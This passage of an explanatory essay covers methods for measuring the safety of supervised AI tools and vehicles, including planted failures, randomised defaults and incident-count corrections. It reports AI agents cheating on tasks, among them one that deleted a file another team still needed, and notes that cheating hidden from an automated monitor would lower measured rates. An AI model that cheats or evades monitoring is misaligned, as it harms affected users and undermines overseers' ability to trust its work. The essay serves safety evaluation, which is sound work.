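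Waymo's results are harder to explain this way. The 68% reduction that IIHS found has an E-value of 5.7, and no driver can take over for the difficult parts of a trip. But an E-value accounts only for hidden differences between the groups, not for crashes that a company failed to record or counted in the wrong group.

### Correcting incident counts

For most AI tools, analysts have only a list of incidents, without mileage or a matched comparison group. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods that health agencies use to track diseases with incomplete data. It corrects counts from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, for reporting delay, exposure and media attention.

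The delay correction estimates how many recent incidents haven't been reported yet. For autonomous vehicles, the fitted curve implies that about 59% of incidents enter the data within 30 days. Six recorded incidents from a month ago would therefore suggest a final count of about ten. The correction assumes that delays stay the same, so if journalists started reporting incidents faster, it would overestimate the recent total.

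For autonomous vehicles, the researchers measured exposure as the miles companies reported driving in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while incidents per mile appeared to fall, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so for those the researchers used a substitute. They took the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, and reduced the weight of older stars by half every two years. They then used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for attention. In simplified form, the model is:

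**expected incidents = exposure × exp(a + b × attention)**

The constants *a* and *b* come from the data, and incidents above the expected number count as excess risk. By this measure, deepfake risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts. The timing held up when the researchers changed several settings, but all the versions relied on GitHub stars, which measure developers' interest in the software. If more people started making deepfakes with phone apps or websites, the model could count growing use as growing risk.

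Adjusting for attention has a problem similar to adjusting for trust. News coverage can lead to more incident reports, but more harm also leads to more searches. Removing everything that rises and falls with searches may therefore remove part of a real increase in harm.

The researchers could test the approach on autonomous vehicles because California requires companies to report collisions. Monthly counts from the two sources were very weakly correlated, at 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20. When the researchers sorted each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

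Some of the mismatch was inevitable, since the database also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a supervising driver. But the result means that changes in the number of news-based incidents are very weak evidence of changes in the number of collisions.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the corrected data instead of letting a model classify the risk. In their example, they read the reports and identified when Waymo and its competitor Cruise expanded or withdrew. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mostly reflect miles driven. This assumption is reasonable for tracking growth, but the method could miss a real decline in safety because of it.

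Even perfect adjustment for delay, exposure and attention wouldn't distinguish a change in a supervised tool from a change in how closely people check it.

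## Designs that control use or measure checking directly

Correcting safety statistics after the fact requires data about tasks, trust and checking that analysts often don't have. Researchers can avoid needing some of this data by deciding in advance which tasks a tool gets, who can use it or where its errors will appear. Each of these designs isolates a different part of the incident rate.

| Design | What researchers control | What they can measure |
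|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task test | The tasks | The tool's failure probability |
| Randomised access | Who can use the tool | The effect of availability on total harm |
| Randomised encouragement or default | Who gets a prompt or setting that favours use | The effect of use on people who respond |
| Planted failures | Where the errors are | The catch rate |

All of them still need a reliable way to record outcomes, because a tool may change how likely people are to notice harm.

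### Fixed-task tests

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

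Every model gets the same tasks, so these differences can't come from users giving one model harder work. But the scores measure only how often an agent cheats, not how often a person would notice and undo the damage. A model that cheats rarely but hides it well could do more harm than one that cheats often and obviously.

The score also gives each scenario equal weight, regardless of how often people give agents tasks like it. Suppose one model cheats every time in a single scenario and never in the other 24, while another cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. Both score 4%. If half of a user's tasks resemble that one scenario, the first model would cheat on 50% of that user's tasks and the second on 4%. An analyst could standardise the score, as with road types, using the failure rate in each scenario and the mix of real tasks, but that mix is usually unknown.

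Small differences between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the items are. It pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Failures can go unrecorded even when tasks are fixed. In evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an automated monitor reads a model's reasoning and actions and labels any cheating it detects. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, but the monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. If a new model cheated just as often but in ways that were harder for the monitor to detect, its measured rate would fall.

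### Randomised access

Researchers can measure a tool's overall effect on harm by randomly assigning access to it and counting all the harm in each group. People with access choose their own tasks and how much to check the tool's output, so the result includes the effects of their reliance.

Suppose a company gives a coding agent to 5,000 of its 10,000 programmers. Over a year, those with access cause 600 incidents and the others cause 500, so access raised the number of incidents among them by 20%. If the programmers with access also completed 50% more tasks, they caused 20% fewer incidents per task. Both results are correct, but they measure different aspects of the tool's safety.

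The company also has to count incidents in work done by hand. If only 250 of the 600 incidents involved the agent, counting those alone would make the agent seem to have halved the harm.

Even a perfectly randomised short trial can give the wrong result, because trust takes time to change. In the feedback model, an improvement halved the harm at first, but almost all the gain disappeared as users became less careful. The Munich taxi company's trial of anti-lock brakes lasted three years, which gave drivers time to adapt. Researchers also need to keep the groups separate. Programmers without access to an agent may still review code that one wrote for a colleague, so it can be better to randomise whole teams.

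### Randomised encouragement and defaults

Researchers often can't forbid people to use a tool that is already on the market. They can still randomly encourage some people to use it, for example with a free trial, or randomly vary a default setting that anyone can change. If *Y₁* and *Y₀* are the average outcomes with and without encouragement, and *U₁* and *U₀* are the shares who use the tool in each group, then:

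**effect of use = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (U₁ − U₀)**

In this invented example, 20,000 programmers use a coding agent that can either ask them to approve each action or run without asking. The developer randomly makes the second setting the default for half of them. There are three kinds of programmer:

| Programmers | Share | Incident rate when approving by hand | Incident rate when the agent runs without asking |
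|---|---|---|---|
| Approve by hand whatever the default | 30% | 2% | |
| Keep the default | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Let the agent run whatever the default | 30% | | 8% |

Changing the default from approving by hand to letting the agent run raises the share of programmers who let it run from 30% to 70%, and the share of all programmers who have an incident from 5.0% to 6.2%. The formula gives (6.2 − 5.0) ÷ (0.7 − 0.3), or 3 percentage points, which is the true effect of letting the agent run on the 40% of programmers who keep whichever default they get.

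Comparing programmers by the setting they used would give a much larger effect. In the group whose default was to let the agent run, 8% of those who kept the default had an incident, compared with 2% of those who switched to manual approval. Half of this 6-point gap exists because programmers who insist on approving by hand have fewer incidents anyway.

The estimate doesn't apply to people who would have made the same choice under either default. It is also valid only if the default pushes no one towards the opposite setting and affects incidents only by changing which setting people use. If the developer announced the new default with a warning about dangerous commands, some programmers might become more careful without changing their setting, and the formula would wrongly attribute any resulting change in incidents to the setting.

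A default that few people follow gives an imprecise estimate. With 10,000 programmers in each group, the 3-point estimate has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way from chance alone. If the default had changed use by only 5 percentage points instead of 40, the margin would be about 12 points, too wide to show whether the setting caused or prevented harm.

### Changes that reach users at different times

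Companies often introduce a change to some customers before others, which can create a natural experiment. Claude Code used to ask users to approve actions by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The change applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, while auto mode stayed optional for the time being for Enterprise customers and people using the agent through cloud platforms (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

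An analyst could compare how incident rates changed on the two sets of plans. Suppose serious incidents fell from 5 to 4 per 1,000 sessions on the plans that switched and rose from 3 to 3.5 on the Enterprise plan. If incidents on the plans that switched would also have risen by 0.5 without the new default, the default prevented 1.5 incidents per 1,000 sessions. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, accounts for lasting differences between customers, but not for differences that change at the same time as the default.

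Several other factors could have affected the comparison. Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's extra computation on 7 August, so more people on the affected plans might have tried auto mode before the switch. Enterprise administrators could turn auto mode on early. Companies may also take longer than individuals to adopt a new model or to trust an agent with harder work.

The change also affected users differently depending on how much they had been checking. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Auto mode could add a check for people who had approved nearly everything in advance, because it ignores the broadest of those approvals. For people who had read every request, it substituted the classifier's judgement for their own. An average effect could hide a benefit to the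 first group and harm to the second.

Anthropic could have learned more by switching each account to the new default on a random date within a few weeks. All accounts would eventually have had the same default, and those still waiting would have been a fair comparison group for those already switched.

### When people won't work without the tool

Random assignment works only for the people and tasks that enter a trial. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that reliance on AI was determining which people and tasks entered. Its first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to finish tasks (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

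Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers finished 4% faster with AI (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these results unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants who answered its survey, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

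Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, so the average saving is 18.5%. If the developer submits only the first 70, even a perfectly randomised trial will find a saving of 5%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair within those 70 tasks, but the trial has no data on the 30 the developer withheld.

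In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger writing as TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much missing tasks and developers affected the results. TFD found a 6% speedup over all of METR's published data. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that their speedups were near the top of those in the data, TFD estimated an overall speedup of about 20%.

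This isn't an upper limit, because the withheld tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. One participant told METR they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. That would be a 90% saving, while the highest speedup TFD estimated for any developer was 25%. But METR's earlier trial showed that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite wrong, so the real saving on such tasks may be smaller.

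The same selection would affect a trial of safety, but the direction of the effect would be harder to predict. Suppose AI and manual work each cause 1 incident per 100 routine tasks, but AI causes 5 per 100 large tasks and manual work causes 2. If developers submit only routine tasks because they don't want to do large ones by hand, the trial will show no difference in safety. If AI were safer on large tasks, the trial would miss that benefit.

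Unfinished tasks can also bias the comparison. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they have to work by hand, the manual tasks they complete will be easier, and AI will look more dangerous by comparison.

METR is considering six other approaches. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, although the results might not apply to their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to submit, but it might deter even more developers from taking part and would need more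 participants to detect the same effect.

The other three approaches are usage records, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. They don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lose the random comparison. Randomised encouragement would keep that comparison but have little effect on developers who already refuse to work without AI. It is more promising for choices people feel less strongly about, such as how an agent asks for permission.

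### Planted failures in airport screening

Researchers usually can't calculate a catch rate because they don't know how many failures everyone missed. A *planted failure* is a harmless error that someone inserts on purpose, so researchers already know where it is. If people catch 80 of 100 planted failures, their catch rate for those failures is 80%.

Airports have long measured baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the system added it. If so, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image.

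Planting also changes the catch rate it measures. Airports use planted images partly to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets and to give screeners feedback. Screeners know they may be tested at any moment, so their catch rate could be too high an estimate for users of an AI tool who don't expect to be tested.

Unrealistic images can inflate the detection rate too. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of planted images. In a representative sample, screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe or lay in plain view on top of a purse. If screeners caught all the unrealistic images, they caught only 82% of the realistic ones.

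Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), tested whether screeners' scores on planted images predict how well they find real prohibited items. The data covered four years at a European airport, with 728 screeners and 1.2 million planted images. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of these. Screeners who detected more of the planted images also found more of the real items, but the detection rate was higher for planted images. Scores on planted images were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but overstated how many real threats screeners would catch.

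Detection of planted images also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise images they had already seen. A software company that repeatedly planted the same few errors would face the same problem, and might conclude that its users were checking more carefully when they had only memorised those errors.

Judging one person takes many planted failures. On average, the airport needed to show each screener about 125 planted images in half a year for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, and 481 for 90%. Estimating the average catch rate of a large group takes far fewer images per person.

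### Planted commands in Claude Code

Anthropic measured how well people supervise Claude Code by planting a failure for them to catch. Its earlier study of users' approvals and interruptions couldn't show this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

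Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier therefore let through about an eighth as many commands as the testers did (11% versus 86%).

The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. Using both checks would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. An analyst who assumed that people and classifiers miss failures independently would overestimate the benefit of combining them.

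About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests. This drop fits Anthropic's account of approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomize how many requests each tester saw before the dangerous one.

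Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would add less harm than the drop in the catch rate suggests, because testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. When the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the share of dangerous commands that get through rises from 83% to 95%, an increase of about a seventh.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have checked less than ordinary users. But being evaluated may have made them check more. An obviously dangerous command is also easier to catch than one whose danger depends on details of the project. The 13.6% figure is strong evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a permission request, but it isn't a good estimate of how often programmers do so in their own work.

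Records of real use are consistent with these findings. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. These figures can't confirm the catch rate, because a careful user would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were safe.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It built the classifier, ran the comparison, and used the article to justify a change that lets Claude Code work for longer without interruption. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the study. A checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so a catch rate should be reported with a false alarm rate.

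There is little independent research to compare it with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found no earlier work on how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. It also cites eye-tracking evidence that people review AI-written code differently from how they say they do, which is a reason to measure their checking instead of asking about it.

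### Flagged sessions from real users

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026, before it changed the default. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

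Unlike the planted-command study, this comparison involved people's own projects and real consequences. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or had safer projects. They may also have given the agent longer and harder tasks, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

A more basic problem is that both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 60 contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 60. If they flag 952 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If they flag 2,500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they flag minor problems more often there, the figure is 2.4%. These match Anthropic's two percentages, even though auto mode is no safer in this example. The difference in flagging could also run the other way, in which case auto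 mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears.

Anthropic found the same pattern at every level of severity it tested, but that doesn't rule out this bias, since a larger number of harmless flagged sessions would lower the percentage at every level. Rating a random sample of all sessions would avoid the problem, though the sample would have to be very large if serious harm is rare.

### Rare harms and near misses

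For very rare harms, even a well-designed trial may never see enough cases. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how safe they are. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has no deaths at all, the distance *n* it needs to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than *F* deaths per mile is:

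**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)**

This comes to 275 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover that distance.

Large fleets have since made such distances easier to reach. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, and owners of Teslas had driven 6.4 billion miles with FSD by late 2025. But the calculation treats all the miles as evidence about one unchanging risk. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion. The calculation assumes that both the system and the way people use it stay the same.

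That assumption is especially doubtful for a tool that people supervise. The rarer a harm is, the longer it takes to collect enough cases, and the more time users have to change where they use the tool and how closely they watch it. Software updates also change the tool. Combining several years of FSD miles would average over many software versions and levels of attention, and the result might not describe the current risk.

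A later message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* proposes asking how much the miles driven add to the confidence developers already had from tests and design work. This can reduce the distance needed, because no company would put a car on the road without evidence that it was safe. The conclusion also depends on how good that evidence was.

Researchers more often study events that happen more frequently. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles of driving for deaths but 65 million for reported crashes, which are about 170 times as common. If near misses were a hundred times as common as reported crashes, 650,000 miles would be enough.

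Near misses are a good substitute for harm only if the two rise and fall together. With a supervised tool, many near misses are failures that a person caught in time, so near-miss counts have the same weakness as disengagement counts. If drivers go from catching 99% of 1,000 dangerous errors to catching 97%, near misses fall from 990 to 970 while crashes triple from 10 to 30.

An analyst who knew the catch rate *c* could correct for this:

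**harmful incidents = near misses × (1 − c) / c**

Researchers can estimate *c* by planting failures, but the estimate has to be precise when people catch nearly everything. Reliably distinguishing a catch rate of 99% from one of 97% takes about 760 planted failures in each period. This is practical for coding agents, because a developer can show users a fake command without running it. Researchers studying driver assistance can't safely plant a dangerous steering error on a public road, so they have to use simulators or test tracks, where drivers know that a mistake won't kill anyone.
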